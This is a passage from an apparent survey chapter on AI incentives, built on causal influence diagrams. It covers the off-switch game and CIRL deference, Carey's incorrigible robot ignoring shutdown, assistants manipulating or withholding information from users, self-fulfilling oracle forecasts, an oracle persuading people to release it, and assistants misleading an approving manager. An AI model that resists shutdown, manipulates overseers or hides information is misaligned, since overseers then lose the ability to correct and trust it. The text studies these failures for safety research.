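The first row matters most for tampering. In the previous section's grid world, an agent trained by reward modeling preferred asking the fool, who approves of everything, to asking the expert, because the fool's answers became its reward. A CIRL agent that knows the fool always approves learns nothing from those answers, so it asks the expert instead.

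### What the machine can gain by influencing people

No arrow enters the human's preferences, $\Theta^H$, so no path leads from the machine's actions to them. The machine therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the preferences, whatever policy the human follows. It can't get more reward by swapping its goal for an easier one. This assumes that the preferences are fixed, and a later section covers machines that can change them.

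The machine can still influence what the human does. One path runs from the machine's action to the next state, then to the human's next action, a later state and its reward. Another runs from the human's action through the machine's later action, and here the machine gains by learning what the human wants.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues include CIRL in a class of designs they call direct learning, in which the agent optimizes the intended reward itself and treats data from users as evidence about it. They show that such an agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. The result requires that the data do not affect the state of the world, are not informative about how the world works, and do not enter the reward directly. The CIRL diagram violates the first condition because the human's actions provide evidence but also affect the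 state of the world. A household robot might therefore leave tools within reach so that its owner repairs a shelf, or lock a door so that she doesn't knock the shelf over. Either action could raise the shared reward without teaching the robot anything about her preferences.

### Why the machine responds to people

To test for a response incentive, we fix the human's policy and treat her actions as chance nodes. The machine observes these actions, which carry information about $\Theta^H$, and $\Theta^H$ affects the reward. The information link from the human's action to the machine's later action therefore survives the test, and the graph admits a response incentive on the human's actions. Deference in CIRL comes from this incentive rather than from a separate rule to obey, because the human's instructions are evidence about the machine's own objective.

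The off-switch game is the standard example. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that doesn't know how much a possible action is worth to the human. The robot can take the action immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. If she misjudges with probability $e$, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth

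$$0.6\cdot 10\,(1-e)-0.4\cdot 10\,e = 6-10e.$$

Waiting is better than acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. Above that, the robot serves her better by bypassing her.

The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, if the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half, waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. Waiting is better only while $e$ is below $1-p$, so a more confident robot defers only if the human makes fewer mistakes.

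| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected benefit from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. In the example these are 6 and 4, so waiting gains 4. A robot that is certain about the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to wait.

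The human's choice also has to depend on her preferences. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, half the value of acting. The diagram has an arrow from preferences to the human's action because her preferences influence what she does, whereas they would not influence lightning.

In the original game, the robot decides before the human does, so deferring means leaving the choice to her. To show the response incentive directly, we can let the robot see whether she presses the switch before it decides whether to comply. If she errs 10% of the time, a press lowers the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good from 60% to about 14%, so it complies. If her error rate is between 40% and 60%, the robot does best to proceed whatever she does, so it has no response incentive. Above 60%, it has a response incentive again, but its best policy is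 to do the opposite of what she asks. The same graph fits all three cases, so showing that a machine responds to people isn't enough to show that it defers to them.

### Human error and the cost of doubt

Real people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action of value $U$ with probability

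$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

Here the $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, not the error rate, and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's value. The second term is the expected loss from overruling the robot's best guess if the human pressed the switch at random. $C$ is the event that she overrules that guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a "fine balance" between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

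The formula can favor disobedience for good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Designers can make a robot more willing to defer to a human by making it more uncertain about the human's preferences, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations where the robot receives a noisy signal of those preferences, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

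The game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, a robot that could discover the action's true value on its own would get 6, more than the $6-10e$ it gets by waiting for a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

### When the machine's model is wrong

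The argument for deference assumes the machine assigns some probability to the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programming error breaks this assumption. In his example, a human recommends actions to a robot, which then decides what to do. One action is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another is always worth 1. The human therefore prefers the first action if $\theta$ is 0, but it is worth $-50$ to her if $\theta$ is 1.

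With probability 0.1, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign, so it calculates the first action's value as $2+52\theta$. This is either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so teaching the robot the correct value of $\theta$ does not change its decision. The error coincides with $\theta=1$ in 5% of games, and the resulting losses average 2.5 over all games. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she recommends.

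Letting the human issue a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. The error doesn't change the causal influence diagram. An arrow still runs from preferences to reward, but the function that computes reward from preferences is wrong. The diagram still admits a response incentive, although this robot has none.

*AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* reports a debate over whether this conditional deference is desirable or a flaw. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot can serve people better by sometimes disobeying their orders. They proved that such disobedience does not lower expected reward if the robot's beliefs about people's preferences are correct. Carey replies that people need a shutdown button most when something in the robot has gone wrong, which is also when those beliefs are likely to be incorrect.

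Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them accurately. If the model fails, the robot defers from then on. Carey objects that the check uses the same model that may be faulty. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as "action *a*." When the human repeatedly chooses the good action, the robot sees her choose *a* every time and concludes that its predictions are perfect. After the trial, it takes the bad action whenever it tries to imitate her.

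Another option is to hard-code the shutdown response. In Carey's example, the human can then order the safe alternative and afterwards a shutdown. This earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty version takes it. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down is fragile too, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button will make the robot avoid it.

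Carey therefore recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system. The robot must have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or beliefs are badly wrong. He thinks designers could describe such a system within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with the TI-ignoring design from the previous section. The agent would learn what people want but plan as if its learning process will never change, so it would have no reason to stop its operators from replacing that process if problems arise.

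### When the machine misunderstands the person

A CIRL machine also needs a model of how preferences lead to behavior. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that it can't learn this model from experience within the game, because it never observes the preferences or the rewards. The designers have to supply it. They might assume that people are noisily rational, but this may not be true of someone the machine has manipulated.

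*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares several designs on a shutdown problem. In one of its examples, a person prefers option 0, 1 or 2, each with equal probability, and reports her preference to the machine. If the machine manipulates her first, she reports the next number up, with 2 wrapping around to 0. A machine that knows this can subtract one and recover her real preference. It expects to do slightly better by manipulating her and decoding her answer than by asking honestly.

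If manipulation affects her differently, the decoding gives the wrong option every time. The expected utility is then −2/3, compared with 0 for shutting down. A machine that follows her report without manipulating her has an expected utility of 2/3 under either model of her. The CIRL objective gives the machine no reason to prefer this safer policy unless it has enough doubt about its model. The preference parameter $\Theta^H$ never changes in the example, so the absence of a path to it doesn't protect against this kind of manipulation.

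### When the human and the machine see different things

CIRL also assumes that both players see the full state of the world. If they don't, they may do best when the machine sometimes bypasses the off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and the machine's model is correct.

Consider an assistant that can install a software update or ask first. Only the user knows whether she needs the update, and only the assistant knows whether it is compatible with her other programs. The four combinations are equally likely, and not installing is worth 0. The invented values of installing are:

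| | Compatible | Not compatible |
|---|---|---|
| She needs the update | 10 | 10 |
| She doesn't need it | 2 | −10 |

If the assistant always asks, the user accepts when she needs the update and otherwise refuses, because installing it would then be worth −4 on average. This policy is worth 5. The assistant does better if it installs compatible updates without asking and asks only about incompatible ones. The user then knows that a request means the update is incompatible, and the policy is worth 5.5. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although neither player makes a mistake and both want the same thing. If it could tell her whether the update is compatible, asking every time would also be worth 5.5.

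Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study whether an assistant might also limit what the human sees. An assistance game is a CIRL-type game in which the assistant shares the human's reward but has to learn it. In the partially observable version, each player receives a separate observation that can depend on both players' actions. A causal influence diagram of this game would need a new path from the assistant's action to the human's observation, then to the human's action and the reward.

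An action interferes with observation if another available action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but would give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who has the first could reproduce the second by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing the true state, but the reverse is impossible. The definition excludes cases in which the assistant hides something as a side effect of doing useful work.

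Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to interfere, even though it has the human's own goals:

- **To send a message.** Suppose only the assistant knows that a bridge is closed, and its only means of communication is to show or hide a weather reading. The two could agree that a hidden reading means the bridge is closed. The human loses the weather report but learns something more important.
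- **To learn a preference.** Suppose a user is choosing between a light laptop and a fast one, and a discount makes the light one the best choice for anybody. If the assistant hides the discount, her choice shows which quality she values, and it can use this when ordering laptops for her later. She may pay too much for the first one.
- **To make a decision easier.** A noisily rational person may make more mistakes with full information than with less.

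As an example of the third case, suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 point or 9 points, with equal probability. With $\beta=1$ in the formula for a noisily rational human, a person who sees the exact difference chooses B about 13% of the time, mostly when the difference is 1. Someone who knows only the average difference, 5, chooses B less than 1% of the time. Hiding the exact difference raises the average gain over always choosing B from about 4.87 to 4.97 points.

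The first reason still applies when the human plays optimally, which seems to conflict with a classic theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's policy as a whole. Hiding a single reading gives the human less information, but under the agreed policy she can learn something from the fact that it was hidden. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

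Such a policy may require the human to communicate in unnatural ways. The second reason to interfere arises when she instead chooses whatever gives the best immediate result. It disappears if she plays optimally or has a channel for telling the assistant her preferences. In the paper's experimental model, an assistant with more private information has a stronger incentive to interfere, but interfering destroys information the human could have used.

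Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference rather than deception because it needn't give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides, and her beliefs remain accurate on average, though less certain. The same is true if she is unsure of the policy but assigns accurate probabilities to the possible policies. A person who takes every observation at face value, however, can form false beliefs. If the assistant set a thermometer to 37 degrees as a signal, she would think the temperature was 37 degrees.

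## Oracles and self-fulfilling predictions

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, such as what a share will cost next week. It can affect the world only through its answers, but these can have large effects because people act on them.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw an oracle with four nodes: a question, an answer, the state of the world that the question is about, and a reward for how well the answer fits that state. The answer is the decision node, with an information link from the question.

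In supervised learning, the question is an input, such as a photograph, and the state is the correct label, such as "cat." The labels come from a source that the system's answers can't influence, so no arrow runs from answer to state. The system can increase its reward only by matching the labels better. Automated theorem proving has the same structure, as do some systems trained on human approval, which the next section covers. After training, such a system keeps answering as if its answers had no effect on the state, even when they do.

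Suppose developers train a share-price forecaster on prices recorded after traders have read its forecasts. The diagram needs another arrow from answer to state, which creates the path answer → state → reward. The graph now admits an instrumental control incentive on the state, by the test from the first section. The forecaster might predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company goes bankrupt and the forecaster receives full reward.

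### Scoring a forecast that people read

In an invented example, an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail. The bank fails 10% of the time if nobody reads the forecast or if the oracle announces that the bank will survive. If the oracle announces that the bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time.

The oracle earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is 0.95 if it announces that the bank will fail and 0.90 if it announces that the bank will survive. It therefore announces failure, which makes the bank far more likely to fail and raises the oracle's expected score by 0.05 points.

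Forecasters often report probabilities, and their employers can pay them by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects the highest score for reporting its true belief, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. The quadratic rule penalizes the forecaster by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The logarithmic rule gives the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened.

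Suppose depositors treat any reported chance of failure above 50% as an announcement that the bank will fail. Two reports, 95% and 10%, then come true when people read them. The table gives the expected score for each report.

| Scoring rule | Report 95%, read | Report 10%, read | Report 95%, unread | Report 10%, unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the right side of 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
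| Quadratic | −0.048 | −0.090 | −0.813 | −0.090 |
| Logarithmic | −0.20 | −0.33 | −2.70 | −0.33 |

All three rules favor 95% when people read the report, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. They favor 10% when nobody reads it.

A designer could reverse the first result by giving the oracle an extra 0.1 points whenever the bank survives. This bonus depends only on the outcome, so the quadratic rule remains proper. If the report is read, a report of 10% then scores 0 on average and a report of 95% scores about −0.04. But the oracle now has a stake in the bank's survival, and the designer would have to decide, for every question, which outcome to reward.

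### Why the best-scoring report is usually inaccurate

In the bank example, depositors respond only to which side of 50% the report falls on. If they respond to the exact figure, the oracle may do best by reporting a probability that is still false after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report a fixed point if it is still accurate once made. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the idea to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that a correct public prediction can exist. For probabilities, a fixed point always exists if people's reaction changes without sudden jumps as the report changes.

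Let $p$ be the reported probability of failure and $f(p)$ the actual probability after people have read the report. The expected quadratic penalty is

$$\big(p-f(p)\big)^2+f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

The first term measures the error in the report, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. At a fixed point, the first term is zero, and a small change in the report barely increases it. The same change can reduce the second term by more, so the oracle does better by giving a slightly inaccurate report that makes the outcome more predictable. The exceptions are fixed points at exactly 50% and those where small changes in the report don't affect the outcome.

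Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run with

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest report of 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. If the oracle reports 100% instead, the actual probability rises to 94.6% and the penalty falls to 0.054. The oracle does best by claiming certainty about a failure that it knows might not happen.

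Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly reports affect outcomes can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as accurate as desired. However, the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than equal errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. Even an accurate oracle may favor some fixed points over others. For a yes-or-no question, it favors the highest or the lowest, so it would never choose 60% in the bank-run example.

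The training method can remove this preference. Suppose developers repeatedly adjust the forecast to match the outcomes that followed the previous forecast. Each adjustment treats those outcomes as given, so the system gets no credit for having influenced them. In the bank-run example, a forecast that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The system may still cause a bank run because of where its training started, but it doesn't choose one to improve its score. A causal influence diagram shows the path from answer to state to reward under either training method, so the analyst also has to know whether the method rewards the system for using that path.

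### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle by what happens when nobody reads its answer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, like the one for counterfactual reward functions, and credit the format to a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl. The answer affects the state in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, where nobody reads it. In the bank example, the two worlds share background variables such as the quality of the bank's loans and how nervous its depositors are. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual state.

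Suppose 100 banks fit the example. Ten fail whatever the oracle announces, 85 fail only if it announces failure, and five always survive. If the oracle announces failure for all of them, 95 fail in the actual world. The shared variables give the banks the same loans and depositors in the counterfactual world, but only ten fail there. The oracle is scored on the counterfactual world, so it gets 10 out of 100 for announcing failure and 90 for announcing survival. The path from the answer to the actual state doesn't continue to the reward, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the actual state.

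Nobody can observe the counterfactual world directly, so the training procedure sometimes makes it real. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the procedure as a toss of a weighted coin after the user submits a question:

- In read mode, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is 0 whatever happens. The reward no longer depends on the state.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle. The answer no longer affects the state.

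The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the state and the ability to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an erasure. If $o$ is the answer, $F$ the quantity in question and $S$ a proper scoring rule, the reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle's best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. If the procedure hides 1% of answers, announcing failure in the bank example earns 0.001 points on average and announcing survival earns 0.009. Making erasures rarer shrinks both numbers but doesn't change which is larger.

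Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned about a more serious danger than false bankruptcies. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement, and that release would normally bring it the highest possible reward. In read mode, the procedure shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 before anybody sees the answer, so the oracle gains nothing from being released afterward.

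The design is especially useful for warnings. Suppose a different bank has an accounting error and has an 80% chance of failing if no one warns its managers, but only a 5% chance if someone does. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would predict survival, because that prediction would be correct 20% of the time and a warning only 5%. A counterfactual oracle would give the warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, since people want to use its predictions to prevent those risks from being realized.

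Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but people still read every answer, so the path from answer to state to reward remains. In the bank example, a choice between two words is enough to cause a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking this oracle only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers, which excludes the bank question.

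### What the counterfactual answer costs

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people see the forecast for a company, it earns 70% of the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, but the oracle isn't rewarded for giving it. In training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. More training can't close this gap, because the oracle is designed to predict profits when the forecast is hidden. Users who want to know what will happen after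 they see a forecast have to estimate its effect themselves.

Training data are also scarce, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the procedure hides 1% of answers, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Hiding more would speed up learning but leave users without an answer more often. Users also can't safely put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle's prediction might account for people reading the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was supposed to remove.

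The scoring machine also needs a precisely defined outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the oracle's answer, because otherwise there is no result to score.

Holtman proposes a version that never hides real answers. The oracle plans with a model in which people always see a blank screen, and it picks the answer that best predicts what happens in that model. Since no answers are hidden, the real world supplies no examples of people seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests using past cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would tell them equally little about the present one. He sees Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration, in which a system tries something to learn what happens.

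A reader who commented online on the 2019 comparison of alignment proposals doubted that the counterfactual oracle removes the incentive. The design relies on an automated scoring system, and the reader asked why we should assume that this system measures the right quantity and that the oracle can't manipulate it. The authors replied that the argument is valid only under those assumptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate.

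The twin network leaves out two possible problems, so it can't be used as evidence against them, but a causal influence diagram can include both. If a hidden answer could exploit a bug in the scoring software, the diagram would need the path answer → scoring software → reward, which represents the reward tampering problem from the second section. If the software counted news reports of bank failures instead of actual failures, the oracle would learn to predict the reports.

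### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) borrows the counterfactual question for Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, meaning one that predicts without pursuing goals. Users could ask how probable an event is, assuming that the system's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. But if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined, and any answer could appear valid. Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure avoids this problem because it sometimes does erase the output. The 2025 paper instead suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

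*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on its training method. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after people read its predictions can affect that training run. Developers can't use those later events to choose which saved version to release, and may add them to a new dataset only to train a later predictor. In a causal influence diagram, the published answer could change the world, but no path would lead from that change back to the score used in training. This extends the supervised-learning diagram to the whole training process. As with the successive agents in reward modeling, one predictor may still influence the data that trains the next.

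Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this predictor can also forecast what will happen if people read its answer. It treats publication as an intervention, as if someone had set the announcement by hand, and estimates what would follow. In the first example, it would estimate that the bank has a 95% chance of failing if the published forecast is 95%, and a 10% chance if the published forecast is 10%. Separate software, called the scaffold, then chooses between these forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is safer. If no forecast would come true once published, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

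The scaffold's choice still affects whether the bank survives, so its selection criteria matter as much as the predictor's accuracy. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* instead proposes that the oracle give a set of values and treat all self-fulfilling ones even-handedly. For the bank, the set would have to include both 10% and 95%. Depositors would learn from it that the outcome depends on what they expect, but not which outcome to prepare for.

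A predictor may acquire goals even if it isn't rewarded for the consequences of its predictions, because a system trained to imitate human writing may also imitate the writers' goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose recording most text as evidence that someone made a claim, and having the predictor estimate separately whether the claim is true. They set out requirements for converting text this way but don't provide a finished algorithm.

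They also give a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would carry more than an acceptable risk of a specified harm despite the scaffold's checks:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To find $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they do in training and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. With invented values of one in a billion for $R_{\text{shell}}$ and 1,000 for $C_{\text{bad}}$, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a predictor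 for causing harm. These arguments are theoretical, and how reassuring the bound is depends on the values they support.

The bound concerns hidden goals in a single predictor. It doesn't cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. Its measure of harm also depends on what is foreseeable from the training data. If the data contain too little about how depositors react to bad news, a predictor without hidden goals may issue a worrying forecast without predicting the bank run that follows.

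## Act-based agents, imitation and iterated amplification

In supervised learning, a system's answers can't affect the labels that determine its score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues remark in one sentence that "act-based agents" share this causal structure. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2015 essay *Act based agents* is on the website Arbital. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences about what to do next and doesn't pursue a long-term goal of its own. It might choose the act the user would choose, or one the user would approve of. The remark is plainly true of the first design but needs qualification for the second.

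To see why, take an assistant that drafts replies to customers' complaints for a manager.

### Imitation

The assistant can learn to write what the manager would write. For each complaint, the manager writes a reply without seeing the assistant's draft, and a program scores the draft by how closely it matches hers. The diagram is the same as for supervised learning, with the complaint as the question, the draft as the answer and the manager's reply as the correct label. The manager's knowledge and mood affect her reply, but the draft doesn't affect them. No causal path from the draft to the score passes through a human variable, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the manager.

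This requires the manager to write her reply before reading the assistant's draft. If she reads the draft first, the diagram gains the path draft → manager's reply → score, and the assistant can raise its score by suggesting words she is likely to adopt.

An independent manager may still be wrong, and an assistant that imitates her copies her mistakes. Suppose she refuses 60% of the refunds that customers deserve, with no pattern the assistant can detect. If the assistant earns a point for each reply that matches hers, its best policy is to refuse all of them. If it instead learns how often she gives each reply and answers in the same proportions, it refuses 60%. The diagram correctly shows that the assistant has no reason to manipulate her, but customers are still refused refunds they deserve.

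Christiano argues in his Arbital essay that act-based agents are nevertheless robust to some errors. Even a system with a vague understanding of people can tell that its user would neither take nor approve of an action that kills her. A roughly correct system would also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, so she could correct its remaining mistakes. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky finds this too optimistic because a system that predicts people might generalize badly. For example, an assistant could match the manager on every ordinary complaint and still respond badly to one unlike any in its training data.

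### Approval of a single act

Suppose the manager reads and rates each draft before anyone sends it. The path from act to score is draft → what she notices → what she expects the reply to achieve → her rating → score. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on all three human variables on this path. If a misleading draft would get a rating of 9 and an honest one 7, the assistant scores higher by misleading her.

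An analyst can still draw this design with the same arrows as supervised learning. The "state" is then a list of the ratings the manager would give to every possible draft, and the score is the entry for the draft the assistant wrote. The assistant can't change the list, so no path leads from the draft to the state. The 2019 remark is correct on this reading, but the diagram doesn't show how a misleading draft gets its 9.

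In either diagram, the assistant earns only an immediate rating, so the customer's later reaction can't affect its score. If it instead earned a point for every closed complaint, it could gain by discouraging customers from writing back.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an online explanation of Christiano's proposals, considers the objection that approval rewards an agent for merely seeming to do what its operator wants. In response, it proposes training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for. The operators then thoroughly check some randomly chosen explanations and punish the agent severely if a justification seems subversive.

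Whether this works depends on how often the checks succeed. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a misleading draft scores 10, an honest one scores 6, and the manager investigates 5% of drafts. If every investigation of a misleading draft exposes it, and an exposed draft scores −100 instead of 10, misleading her scores 4.5 on average, which is worse than honesty. If investigations expose only half of the misleading drafts, misleading her scores 7.25 on average, which is better than honesty. The assistant's explanations also affect the score through the manager's beliefs, and the checks change the average score without removing that path.

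### Approval over many acts

If the assistant instead maximizes the sum of its ratings, an early draft can affect later ratings. It might change how much the manager trusts the assistant, what she expects from a reply or how carefully she reads. The diagram now contains the path first draft → manager's trust → later ratings → total score, and another path through customers and their next complaints.

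Suppose the manager rates each honest draft 6. If the first draft is flattering, the manager rates it only 5 but gives every later draft an 8. Over four complaints, the ratings total 24 for honesty and 29 for flattery. An assistant that considers one rating at a time chooses honesty, because 6 is more than 5.

| Design | Human variables between act and score | Same arrows as supervised learning? |
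|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an independent human | none | yes |
| Approval of one act | what the overseer notices, expects and decides about that act | only if the diagram treats her possible ratings as a fixed list |
| Approval summed over many acts | the same, plus her lasting beliefs, standards and preferences | no |

### Iterated amplification

Christiano acknowledges that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. He expects users to keep up by using other AI systems and by taking days, if necessary, to evaluate a decision that a machine makes in seconds. Iterated amplification builds help from AI systems into training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone, such as managing the security of a large computer network.

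Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. One round of training has four steps:

1. A person splits the question into easier ones, such as what could go wrong with each component.
2. Copies of the current system answer these subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. A new system learns to give that combined answer when it receives the original question.

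The new system then answers the subquestions in the next round. The person never has to read the whole document, and the system can gradually learn to answer questions that she couldn't answer alone.

A task from the 2018 experiments shows how fast the ability can grow. A rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number in that range, and the task is to find where a given number ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. If a system can apply the rule once, a person can work out two applications by asking it where the number goes and then where the result goes. A system that learns from those answers can help the person work out four applications, and six rounds of doubling are enough to reach 64.

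In the diagram by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, the original question leads to subquestions, weaker systems answer them, and their answers are combined into a target answer. The new system receives the original question and gives its own answer, and the reward depends on both this answer and the target. The only arrow out of the new system's answer leads to the reward, so within one round that answer cannot affect the target or the person who wrote it. The diagram has the same structure as the one for imitation, except that a person and her assistants produce the target instead of a person alone.

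As with the assistants in recursive reward modeling, the diagram can't show whether a weaker system has its own reason to mislead the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, with the current system's help, also inspects the system in training whenever its target changes. Inspection adds a path to the score through the person's judgment if developers subtract points for a bad result, but not if they only stop training. Christiano and colleagues also expect many important applications to use the person and her assistants to provide a reward instead of a target answer. The new system's answer would then affect the reward through their judgment, as in the approval design.

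Amplification may also accumulate small errors. In the number task, suppose 1% of the answers about a single application of the rule are wrong, independently of one another, and each later system copies its targets exactly. An answer about 64 applications depends on 64 of these simple answers, so it has about a 47% chance of relying on at least one wrong one. A person who checks the subanswers could catch some mistakes, but the diagram is the same whether or not she does.

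Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational tasks, including the number task. Their systems learned almost as quickly as systems trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up difficult real questions. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* questions the method on theoretical grounds. It finds no existing model of agents under which repeated consultation of this kind would work, and says it would be hard to show that people fit such a model.

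### When one round affects the next

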